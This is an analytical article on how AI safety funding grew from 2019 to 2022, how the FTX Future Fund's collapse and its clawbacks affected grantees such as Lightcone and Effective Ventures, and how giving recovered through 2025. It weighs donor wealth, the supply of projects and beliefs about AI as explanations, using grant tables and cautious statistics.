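The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so all its grants fell within the two-year clawback period. Grants made after McAleese's cut-off at the start of August looked easiest to recover, but older ones were also at risk. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023) mentions only the 90-day rule, which made earlier grants look safer than they were.

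A 1998 law protects many donations by individuals, usually up to 15% of their yearly income, but not donations by companies. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thinks Congress should have extended it to companies or foundations. A commenter replied that this would not have helped FTX's grantees, because the law doesn't protect gifts from a donor who intended to defraud creditors. The commenter also worried about incentives, since most owners of a failing company would rather see its money go to charity than to creditors. That is a strong argument against protecting large gifts made shortly before a collapse, but a weaker one against protecting a few thousand dollars that a student received and spent on rent.

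### What the recipients paid back

FTX's new managers asked everyone who had received payments to return them by the end of February 2023. They did not name the Future Fund, and none of its grantees had received a formal demand at that point, according to The Deep Dive. Some grantees tried to repay before a court could order them to, ABI reports.

The Alignment Research Center was one of the groups that repaid voluntarily. It had kept the option to reconsider if FTX's customers recovered all their money, but by 2024 it had returned its $1.25 million grant, less legal and administrative expenses.

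The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives the total as $26,786,503, which is everything the two charities received from FTX in 2022. Britain's charity regulator, the Charity Commission, puts the British part at $4,246,503 in its *Charity Inquiry*, which leaves $22.54 million for the American charity. A commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes* says the FTX estate's court papers give the same sum for the American charity.

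In return, the estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million that FTX had sent the American charity in 2018 and 2019. The commenter thought the 2018 payments would have been hard to recover because they were more than four years old.

Little of the Effective Ventures money was for AI safety. Most of the American charity's share was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and the donation-pledge group Giving What We Can. Effective Ventures says the repayment came from FTX's own money and from donors who agreed to its use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the repayment. If he was right, the projects kept their budgets, but Open Philanthropy had less to give to others.

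The estate also looked into the Center for AI Safety. On 25 October 2023, the estate's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to make the centre hand over information about at least $6.5 million it had received from FTX, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The centre had refused earlier requests, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). These reports make the $6.5 million figure much more certain than it was when Longterm Wiki was the only source. The subpoena would not itself require repayment, and neither report gives an outcome.

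Lightcone's case was the most contentious. FTX had given Lightcone about $4 million in grants and paid a $1 million deposit for its purchase of a property in Berkeley. The estate listed six transfers, three before 13 August 2022 and three after. Habryka says Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all the grant money by the time FTX collapsed. The deposit was due back that week, and he says it stayed with the company handling the sale because nobody at FTX was left to receive it.

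He also acknowledges that Lightcone ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023, on several lawyers' advice, and later thought that was a mistake. Lightcone offered between $700,000 and $900,000, a large share of its assets. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and sued for the full $5 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund a settlement. The two sides eventually settled. CinnasVerses, a critic of Lightcone posting on a discussion forum, quotes Lightcone as saying that Tallinn helped fund the settlement, but gives no amount.

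Most small grantees seem to have kept their money. The estate said in its court papers on Effective Ventures that suing many of the people who received grants through the charity would cost more than it was worth. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a freelance researcher, Elizabeth, describes receiving $33,000 in the summer of 2022 and having about a fifth left when FTX collapsed. No one sued her before the deadline. She then spent months emailing the estate to offer the remainder, got no reply, and decided to give it to a food charity. Everyone she knew in the same position was keeping the money.

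FTX customers did better than most people had expected in 2022. Elizabeth puts their recovery at about 120% of what FTX owed them. The estate's investments helped, including its Anthropic shares, which a judge allowed it to sell after a compromise with objecting customers, as ABI reports. But the estate valued each claim at November 2022 prices. Bitcoin had since risen about sixfold, so customers who had held bitcoin on FTX were still far worse off than if FTX had returned their coins.

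### Three measures of the loss

How much of the growth in AI safety funding FTX's collapse undid depends on which loss one measures. These are rough ranges for AI safety alone:

| Measure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid and taken back | $2 million | $16 million |
| Money promised and never paid | $3 million | $18 million |
| Giving expected in each year from 2023 | $30 million | $175 million |

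The low estimate of recovered money is the sum of the Alignment Research Center's grant, half of the Long-Term Future Fund's $750,000 and Lightcone's lowest offer. The high estimate is based on the assumptions that the Center for AI Safety and Lightcone returned every grant, and that 15% of the Effective Ventures repayment was for AI, the same share as in the Future Fund's giving up to June 2022. The true figure is probably well below $16 million, since nobody has reported a repayment by the Center for AI Safety and organisations that have spent their grants rarely repay them in full.

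The high figure for unpaid promises assumes that the Future Fund paid only $90 million of the $210 million it had committed, and that 15% of the rest was for AI. The low figure starts from Elizabeth's statement that FTX gave $190 million to philanthropic causes. If all of that was Future Fund money that had reached grantees, only $20 million was left unpaid. Her figure also covers giving before the Future Fund existed, so the low estimate understates the unpaid amount. Even a small unpaid grant was serious for some people. A doctoral student at Cambridge told Reuters he had to leave his course when the money did not arrive.

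The loss of expected giving was much larger. Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, estimated that funders had lost several hundred million dollars a year compared with their expectations twelve months earlier. If that means $200 million to $500 million, and AI's share stayed at 15%, the AI portion of the loss would be $30 million to $75 million a year. The Future Fund liked regranting best, though, and 35% of its regrantors' money went to AI. At that rate, the AI portion would be $70 million to $175 million a year. The fund's actual pace in 2022, about $64 million a year, falls between the low ends of these two ranges.

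Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. FTX's collapse cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of all future giving to that field by more than half. If the Future Fund had given $20 billion, with only 15% going to AI, the loss to AI would be $3 billion. But the forecast depended on a fortune that Bankman-Fried did not have, so the loss was partly the correction of a mistaken belief about how much money there would be.

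The belief still affected decisions. When it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that a 1% cut in a field's funding makes the next dollar about 1% more useful, because better projects then go unfunded. If forecast funding drops by half, the next dollar is therefore assumed to be about twice as useful. Open Philanthropy had just raised its funding bar, and Berger used this argument to explain why it also planned to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it found enough good projects.

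### Giving in 2023 and 2024

Other funders did not replace the Future Fund quickly. This table tracks AI safety grants from the three largest sources of 2022, in millions of dollars. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), it uses the wide count, which includes groups that work only partly on AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving) | 74 | 46 | 64 | about 400 |
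| SFF | 12 | 30 | 13 | 29 |
| FTX Future Fund | 20 to 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total by award year | 107 to 119 | 76 | 77 | about 430 |
| Total spread over the grant term | 114 to 126 | 92 | 74 | about 270 |

The spread total uses the actual terms of Open Philanthropy's larger grants up to 2022 and assumes that later grants lasted two years. The award-year figures for Open Philanthropy in 2023 and 2024 come from McAleese. He also counted $111.2 million in AI safety funding from all sources in 2024. Of that, $10 million came from the US National Science Foundation and about $13 million from funds set up by AI companies, which leaves about $88 million from other sources.

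Total giving fell by 29% to 36% in 2023. In July of that year, McAleese had predicted a fall of about 30%, which was close, although Skoglund and Jona thought he was underestimating Open Philanthropy. FTX accounted for only part of the fall, because Open Philanthropy's own AI grants fell by $28 million, about as much as the Future Fund had given. SFF's increase of $18 million made up for less than half of the combined loss. SFF gave $21 million across all causes in the first half of 2023, more than in the whole of 2022, but its AI giving fell back to $13 million in 2024.

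Open Philanthropy had recovered about half of its investment losses by March 2024, so a shortage of money doesn't fully explain the fall. Berger blamed slow hiring. Giving to reduce catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff choosing those grants had only doubled. In September 2023 Cotra was Open Philanthropy's only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety.

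The largest funder had money but too few people to assess projects, while smaller funders had people ready to assess them but were running out of money. Skoglund and Jona reported that the Long-Term Future Fund was short by about $450,000 a month. Two new funds, Lightspeed Grants and the Nonlinear Network, received about 600 and 500 applications for relatively little money.

More money in the field did not help every group that FTX had supported. In late 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure had about $200,000 in the bank and asked readers of *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* for about $3 million to cover the next year. It wrote that most of its earlier funders could no longer support it, or expected to give less, for reasons largely unrelated to how well it used the money.

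### Grants missing from the databases

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are less reliable than those for 2022, because funders had not yet published all their grants when people added them up. The EA Forum user Jacco had this problem when updating Maule's dataset in 2025. The initial data showed effective altruist giving falling steadily after 2022, and a reader calculated that the longtermist part had dropped 13% in real terms between 2022 and 2024.

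Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco switched to figures that allowed for unpublished grants, added more funders, and withdrew the conclusion that giving was falling. Jacco's estimate for GiveWell had a similar flaw. It doubled the grants listed for the first half of the year, which gave a total about $155 million below the $350 million that GiveWell itself expected to give.

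McAleese compiled his 2024 figures in January 2025, so they probably leave out some 2024 grants. If the database was missing 32% to 40% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2024, that year's total by award date would have matched the 2022 total, a year earlier than in the table.

### When giving passed the 2022 level

The turning point is 2025 by both counting methods. The $400 million for that year is the sum of 226 grants that Coefficient Giving had published in two of its funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. Some of those grants were not for AI safety, and McAleese's stricter method would probably give a lower figure. But the 2025 total would fall below 2022's only if the true figure were less than a quarter of $400 million by award year or less than a third by the spread method.

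If every grant Open Philanthropy made in 2023 lasted a single year, the 2023 total under the spread method would be about $115 million, roughly level with 2022, before falling again in 2024. That is unlikely because many of its large grants run for two years or more.

SFF gave $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025, including between $28 million and $31 million for AI. AI's share was about 86%, up from 68% in 2022, while causes such as nuclear risk received less. New funders also became more important. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit interested in AI misuse and in cooperation between AI systems, gave about $30 million. The main AI safety funders gave about $550 million in total that year, though this counts some money twice because they fund one another.

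Plans for 2026 are larger still. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion for AI, the most the Future Fund had said it might give to all its causes in a year. Longview would give roughly $350 million if it gives as much in the second half of the year as in the first, though the same kind of extrapolation misled Jacco. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may add about $250 million for "AI resilience", a category that also includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. With the smaller funds' plans, these forecasts add up to nearly $1.8 billion, about 15 times the 2022 total.

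Some of that money will last beyond 2026. For example, Kairos, which trains people for AI safety work, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years.

EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that has full-time staff. Lightcone, which the FTX estate sued over its FTX grants, now runs its own fund. Lightcone plans to distribute about $20 million in 2026 using SFF's S-Process, with money from donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz.

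## The combined totals for 2019 to 2022, and what drove them

AI safety grants rose between 2019 and 2022, but they either less than doubled or grew about seventeenfold, depending on how they are counted. Most of that difference comes from how a few large Open Philanthropy grants are dated, so the table shows Open Philanthropy's AI grants, in millions of dollars, by award date, by the year in which it seems to have counted them in its annual reviews, and spread over the grant term.

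| Funder | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, by award date | 60.0 | 12.4 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Open Philanthropy, by annual review | 5.0 | 32.3 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
| Open Philanthropy, spread over the term | 24.3 | 19.7 | 52.1 | 81.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 0.5 to 2.2 | 2.0 to 4.8 | 6.4 to 15.5 | 7.0 to 12.4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 to 4.0 | 4.6 |
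| FTX Future Fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 to 32 |
| Cryptocurrency gifts, by award date | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency gifts, spread | 0 | 0 | 11.5 | 7.5 |

The think tank CSET has a large effect on the spread row. It counts for $11 million in 2019 and $24 million in 2022, when its founding grant from Open Philanthropy overlapped with the three-year renewal that Good Ventures lists. CSET won no new large grant in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* puts that class at $1.84 million over five years, which adds less than $0.4 million to 2022. The total is an estimate because tuition costs and exchange rates may change.

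SFF's lower figures include only groups that work mainly on AI, and its higher figures add groups that work partly on it. The Long-Term Future Fund's figures are half of its total grants, McAleese's estimate of the AI share, and for 2021 they are based on the fund's expected spending. The cryptocurrency rows cover the two gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute's $25 million programme. The spread version assumes the programme lasts five years and counts MIRI's anonymous gift at $2.5 million a year, the amount the donor allowed.

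Adding the rows gives three sets of totals:

| Millions of dollars | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Growth from 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By award date | 61 to 63 | 15 to 18 | 126 to 137 | 106 to 123 | 1.7- to 2.0-fold |
| By annual review | 6 to 8 | 35 to 38 | 119 to 131 | 93 to 110 | 13- to 17-fold |
| Spread over the term | 25 to 27 | 22 to 25 | 72 to 83 | 121 to 138 | about 5-fold |

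The high totals for 2021 count up to $2.1 million twice, because Tallinn gave that much to the Long-Term Future Fund through SFF. Without the cryptocurrency gifts, giving would be higher in 2022 than in 2021 by every method. Published amounts can also change. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy have published two totals for the awards from the deep learning call, $14.46 million and $16.60 million, and the tables use the larger.

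### How the totals compare with other estimates

The spread total is the best guide to how much money researchers had, but its 2019 figure is probably too low because it leaves out many of Open Philanthropy's smaller grants and any donor who published nothing. Todd roughly estimated $40 million for that year. If he was right, funding grew about threefold by 2022 instead of fivefold.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated in his book *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. All three totals for that year fall within his range, so his estimate doesn't help in choosing among them.

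McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* allows a closer check. It puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 12% of the funder's total giving. If the $336 million covers grants to the end of 2024, subtracting McAleese's figures for 2023 and 2024 leaves $226 million for 2017 to 2022. The award-date totals for those six years add up to $255 million, or $225 million without the $30 million for OpenAI. McAleese may have left OpenAI out, though such a close match is probably partly luck.

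His total for SFF is about $53 million, including $30 million for 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for 2019 to 2022, compared with $16 million in the narrow count and $35 million in the wide one. His definition of AI safety was therefore closer to the one used for the narrow count.

### Who accounts for the rise

Each funder's share of the increase between 2019 and 2022 depends heavily on the method:

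| Funder | By award date | By annual review | Spread over the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 24% to 32% | 55% to 65% | 52% to 60% |
| FTX Future Fund | 41% to 56% | 22% to 32% | 20% to 30% |
| SFF | 11% to 21% | 7% to 11% | 6% to 10% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 7% to 9% | 4% to 5% | 4% |
| Cryptocurrency gifts | 0 | 0 | 7% to 8% |

Counting grants by award date makes FTX look like the main source of growth, mostly because the CSET grant makes Open Philanthropy's 2019 figure so high that its later growth looks small. Under the other two methods, Open Philanthropy supplied somewhat more than half of the increase and FTX between a fifth and a third.

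By the spread method, FTX, SFF and the cryptocurrency gifts supplied between 36% and 45% of the rise. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency fortunes or, in Tallinn's case, under a pledge linked to the price of ether. The growth therefore came from two kinds of donor. Open Philanthropy had a large fortune behind it throughout and chose how much of it to use, whereas the cryptocurrency donors became able to give much more within about two years.

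CSET accounts for nearly a quarter of Open Philanthropy's own increase. The last $10 million of the OpenAI grant raises the 2019 figure, which makes the growth look smaller. If that grant isn't counted as AI safety funding, the combined spread total grew about eightfold.

### Scaling results, forecasts and essays

If new evidence about AI persuaded donors to give more, their grants should have risen after it appeared. The table below shows the total, in millions of dollars, of Open Philanthropy's AI grants of more than $4 million in the twelve months before and after each of four dates.

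| Dividing date | Twelve months before | Twelve months after |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020, just after GPT-3 | 7.7 | 20.0 |
| October 2020, just after Cotra posted her forecast | 7.7 | 58.9 |
| July 2021, when Karnofsky began his essays | 20.0 | 78.2 |
| October 2021, after he had finished them | 58.9 | 54.8 |

Large grants rose after three of the four dates. But moving the last dividing date by three months changes a fourfold rise to a slight fall, because CSET's $38.9 million renewal is dated August 2021. Open Philanthropy usually takes one to three months to develop a proposal, so its staff were probably already working on that renewal when the first essays came out.

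GPT-3 is also a doubtful explanation for the growth, because the only large grants in the following year were the CSET and CHAI renewals, which Open Philanthropy might well have made anyway.

Another test is whether AI took a larger share of Open Philanthropy's giving. Growing concern about AI should raise that share, whereas more money alone might increase giving to every cause. Counting grants by award date, AI's share rose from 6% in 2020 to 18% in 2021, then fell to 11% in 2022. Based on the annual reviews, it was 16%, 17% and 9% in those years. These shares are slightly too high because Open Philanthropy published its total giving only as "over" a round number.

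Either way, AI's share in 2022 was no higher than the 12% that McAleese calculates for the whole period since 2017. Leaving out the $150 million competition for other foundations' programmes raises the 2022 share to between 12% and 15%, still below or close to the share in 2021. By then the scaling laws, GPT-3, the forecasts and the essays were all public. Karnofsky, who wrote the essays, had also overseen the whole longtermist portfolio since June 2021, as Karnofsky and Berger explain, so he was in a good position to act on them.

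The funders' own explanations also suggest that new evidence about AI had little effect on how much they spent. Cotra wrote that moving her AI forecasts to earlier dates made no practical difference to Open Philanthropy's AI spending. Beckstead, at the FTX Future Fund, gave more weight to his long-held beliefs than to recent results. The evidence had a clearer effect on the kind of work donors funded, such as the call for deep learning proposals and research on trends in computing.

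### Fortunes

This table compares the approximate prices of Meta shares and ether at the end of each year with the grants made during it:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta share | $205 | $273 | $336 | $120 | $354 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI grants, by award date | $60 million | $12 million | $73 million | $74 million | $46 million |
| Ether | $130 | $740 | $3,700 | $1,200 | $2,300 |
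| SFF's grants mainly or partly for AI | $2 million | $5 million | $16 million | $12 million | $30 million |

SFF's grants rose and fell with the price of ether, though less sharply. Between 2020 and 2021, the price quintupled and SFF's AI giving roughly tripled. Tallinn's pledge explains most of that increase, so wealth is a good explanation for SFF's giving. Wealth also explains why the FTX Future Fund existed and why a donor could give MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency in 2021.

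Meta's share price is a poor explanation for Open Philanthropy's AI grants, at least within a single year. The shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022 while AI grants stayed level. In 2023 the shares nearly tripled and AI grants fell by 38%.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants appear to match Meta's share price much better if we assume each year's grants depend on the price at the end of the year before. Meta's price rose in 2020 and 2021, fell in 2022, then rose in 2023 and 2024. The grants did the same one year later, reaching about $400 million in 2025. All five changes agree in direction, but each series rose four times and fell once, so the two falls would coincide one time in five even if the series were unrelated. The delay is also an after-the-fact assumption that improves the fit.

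Open Philanthropy's $73 million in AI grants in 2021 was about 0.3% of the $22.5 billion that 80,000 Hours attributed to it, which is a stronger reason to doubt that a lack of money had held those grants back. It could have given several times as much from an ordinary year's investment returns. Berger wrote that the fall in assets during 2022 "makes tradeoffs much more direct", which implies that AI and global health had hardly competed for money before then.

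Wealth may still have affected the overall plan. In the review of 2020, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to work out how quickly to increase its giving, so the organisation already expected to grow. According to Berger, its main donors planned to give away almost everything within their lifetimes. A larger fortune with the same deadline eventually means larger yearly grants to whichever causes can use them.

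### Good projects and the people to find them

Berger credited the growth in longtermist spending to a better supply of good projects, and the recipients' founding dates support this explanation. Redwood Research was the only large new grantee in 2021, with 13% of Open Philanthropy's AI money. In 2022, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, Epoch, the Alignment Research Center, the Fund for Alignment Research and the SERI MATS training programme together received $25.6 million, or 34% of that year's AI money. None of the six existed at the end of 2019, so Open Philanthropy could not have funded them then, however concerned it was about AI.

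But his statement covers all longtermist work, and AI may not have accounted for most of the growth. Open Philanthropy's AI grants stayed level or fell in 2022, depending on the count. Its longtermist grants to build the effective altruism movement came to about $72 million that year, nearly as much as its AI grants. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* put all the movement-building grants in Maule's tally for 2020 and 2021 at $30.4 million. Maule may have defined the category more narrowly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that movement-building funding grew much faster than AI funding in 2022.

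The number of good opportunities a funder finds also depends on who is looking. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy identified hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects through open calls for applications. Many of those people were presumably available earlier, but nobody had asked them. Grantmaking was therefore limited partly by the number of grantmakers.

The FTX Future Fund is an even better test of whether good projects were scarce. If they had been, its small team should have struggled to place about $5 million a month in AI projects. Instead, its regrantors helped it find opportunities that Open Philanthropy had not funded.

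How many good opportunities a funder has also depends on its funding bar, which in turn depends on how much money it expects to have and how much other donors are giving. When Open Philanthropy raised its bar at the end of 2022, about 45% of its longtermist funding from the previous 18 months would no longer have qualified, even though the projects had not got worse.

The supply explanation is most convincing as the modest claim that new organisations made it possible to spend more, while a shortage of staff slowed the spending. Supply can't be completely separated from wealth, because funders' wealth partly determines what they consider worth funding.

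### The comparison with GiveWell

Open Philanthropy also increased its support for charities that have nothing to do with AI. It allocated $100 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2020, $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022. Here is how that growth compares with its AI grants:

| | GiveWell support | AI, by award date | AI, by annual review | AI, spread over the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
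| 2020 to 2021 | 3.0-fold | 5.9-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2021 to 2022 | 1.2-fold | 1.0-fold | 0.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 2020 to 2022 | 3.5-fold | 6.0-fold | 1.9-fold | 4.1-fold |

Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell charities, such as those providing malaria nets and deworming, tripled in 2021 for reasons unrelated to GPT-3. Growth on that scale therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to AI, and on two of the three counts AI safety funding grew more slowly than GiveWell support did in 2021. Other donors also gave more. GiveWell raised $293 million in its 2020 reporting year and $595 million in 2021. If those totals include Open Philanthropy's contributions, everyone else's giving rose by about half, from $193 million to $295 million.

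The comparison does not show that the same cause drove both increases. Karnofsky's review describes how Open Philanthropy settled on $100 million for 2020. Two staff members, Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta, built a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to compare spending now with saving for later. The model accounted for how quickly the best opportunities would run out, how fast other donors would increase their giving, and what return Open Philanthropy expected on its assets. GiveWell also expected to find more cost-effective programmes in the coming years and asked for funding that grew gradually.

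The model explicitly included money as an input, and events bore this out. Open Philanthropy cut its planned GiveWell allocation when the stock market fell in 2022, but made no comparable cut to AI until its pause that November. Charities that hand out bed nets can absorb hundreds of millions of dollars, so the donors' wealth limits what they receive. AI safety groups were too small for the donors' wealth to limit their funding much. Both budgets grew quickly in 2021, but that wealth probably had a more direct effect on the GiveWell budget.

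### What happened when the evidence grew stronger

The year after the FTX collapse gives better evidence than the earlier years of whether budgets depended more on donors' beliefs about AI or on how much money they had. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so donors had stronger evidence of rapid progress than ever before. But they had less money, and the Future Fund was gone. If their beliefs had determined budgets from year to year, AI grants should have risen, but the three main funders' total fell by about a third.

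A separate count of Open Philanthropy's grants shows a change in the same direction. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) found that technical AI safety funding had fallen from a peak in 2022. Funding for 2024 had reached $28 million by October, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarking, which measure what models can do, and about $9 million to all other technical work. Stronger models may well have made donors more interested in testing them, but this changed the mix of grants while the total fell.

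SFF, by contrast, more than doubled its AI giving in 2023. Ether's low that year was only about a third above its 2022 low, so Tallinn gave much more than his formula required. He may have done so because he was alarmed by AI progress or wanted to fill part of the gap left by FTX.

This test is flawed because belief, wealth and the number of funders all changed at once. It shows that stronger evidence did not outweigh a smaller fortune, the loss of a funder and a shortage of staff. Without those setbacks, giving might have risen in 2023.

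### The case for belief

Beliefs about AI still mattered because they decided which cause a rich donor picked, though they do not explain why the new wealth arrived in 2021. Many people grew rich from technology shares and cryptocurrency in 2020 and 2021, yet a handful of donors still paid for most AI safety work. Unlike the others, these donors already thought advanced AI could be catastrophic. Tallinn had thought so since 2009, and Karnofsky had made the case for a large programme in 2016. If Bankman-Fried had not chosen people who shared that view, his money would have gone elsewhere.

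Belief can also affect spending slowly. Karnofsky's 2016 essays led to a grantmaking programme, which needed staff and organisations to fund, and those organisations needed founders. The supply of projects depends partly on belief. Christiano started the Alignment Research Center and others started Redwood because they thought the problem urgent, and some of the people who joined them may have been persuaded by GPT-3's results. When a funder then says that it gave more because there were more good projects, the scaling results may be part of the reason even if nobody at the funder changed their mind.

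Karnofsky's own actions fit this account. On 8 March 2023 he took leave from Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety, starting with possible standards for deciding when a system is too dangerous to deploy. He had become more concerned about AI, or at least more willing to act on that concern, in a year when Open Philanthropy's AI grants fell.

The later figures offer some support too. Readers of Jacco's 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* suspected that AI was crowding out other longtermist causes. Jacco rechecked Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for other longtermist areas was about the same as in the previous five years. He concluded that the extra AI money was either new or came from causes outside longtermism. One reader doubted this because several well-known groups working on other global catastrophes had shrunk. If Jacco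 was right, Open Philanthropy was by then favouring AI over its other causes, which it had not clearly done in 2022.

The argument's weakness is that a delay of unknown length can fit almost any record. With a one-year delay, the 2020 results would explain the 2021 jump. A two-year delay would predict a jump in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's AI awards barely moved, and a three-year delay would connect ChatGPT with the 2025 surge. All three delays are plausible, since hiring a grantmaker or founding an organisation can take that long. A proper test would have required stating the delay before seeing the grants.

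### What four yearly totals can't show

There are only four yearly totals and at least three explanations to test. A regression with three explanatory variables and a constant will fit any four numbers exactly, whether or not the variables had any effect. The yearly figures therefore can't show what share of the rise came from wealth, supply or belief.

With only four annual totals, any single explanation must have a correlation above 0.95 with them to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. The correlation between Open Philanthropy's spread totals and time is 0.92, so even the upward trend is not statistically significant. The test has almost no power with so few years, though, and there is little doubt that Open Philanthropy gave more in 2022 than in 2019.

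The totals also depend on fewer decisions than they seem to. Four grants, two to CSET and one each to CHAI and Redwood, made up 93% of Open Philanthropy's recorded AI money in 2021. If its staff had finished the CSET renewal five months later, the 2021 total would have been $34 million and the 2022 total $113 million. The growth would then have appeared a year later, after the essays instead of during them, even though the reasons for the grants were the same.

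Longer series have also produced poor forecasts. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, written in July 2022, extended a straight line through seven years of data and predicted $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus expected less for both years. In 2025 the same funder published grants worth about $400 million in its AI and catastrophic-risk funds.

Others had made the opposite mistake a year earlier. In March 2021 the blogger Applied Divinity Studies asked why effective altruism had not grown since 2015, using the money it moved as a main measure. GiveWell then doubled its fundraising that year, and the FTX Future Fund opened eleven months after the post.
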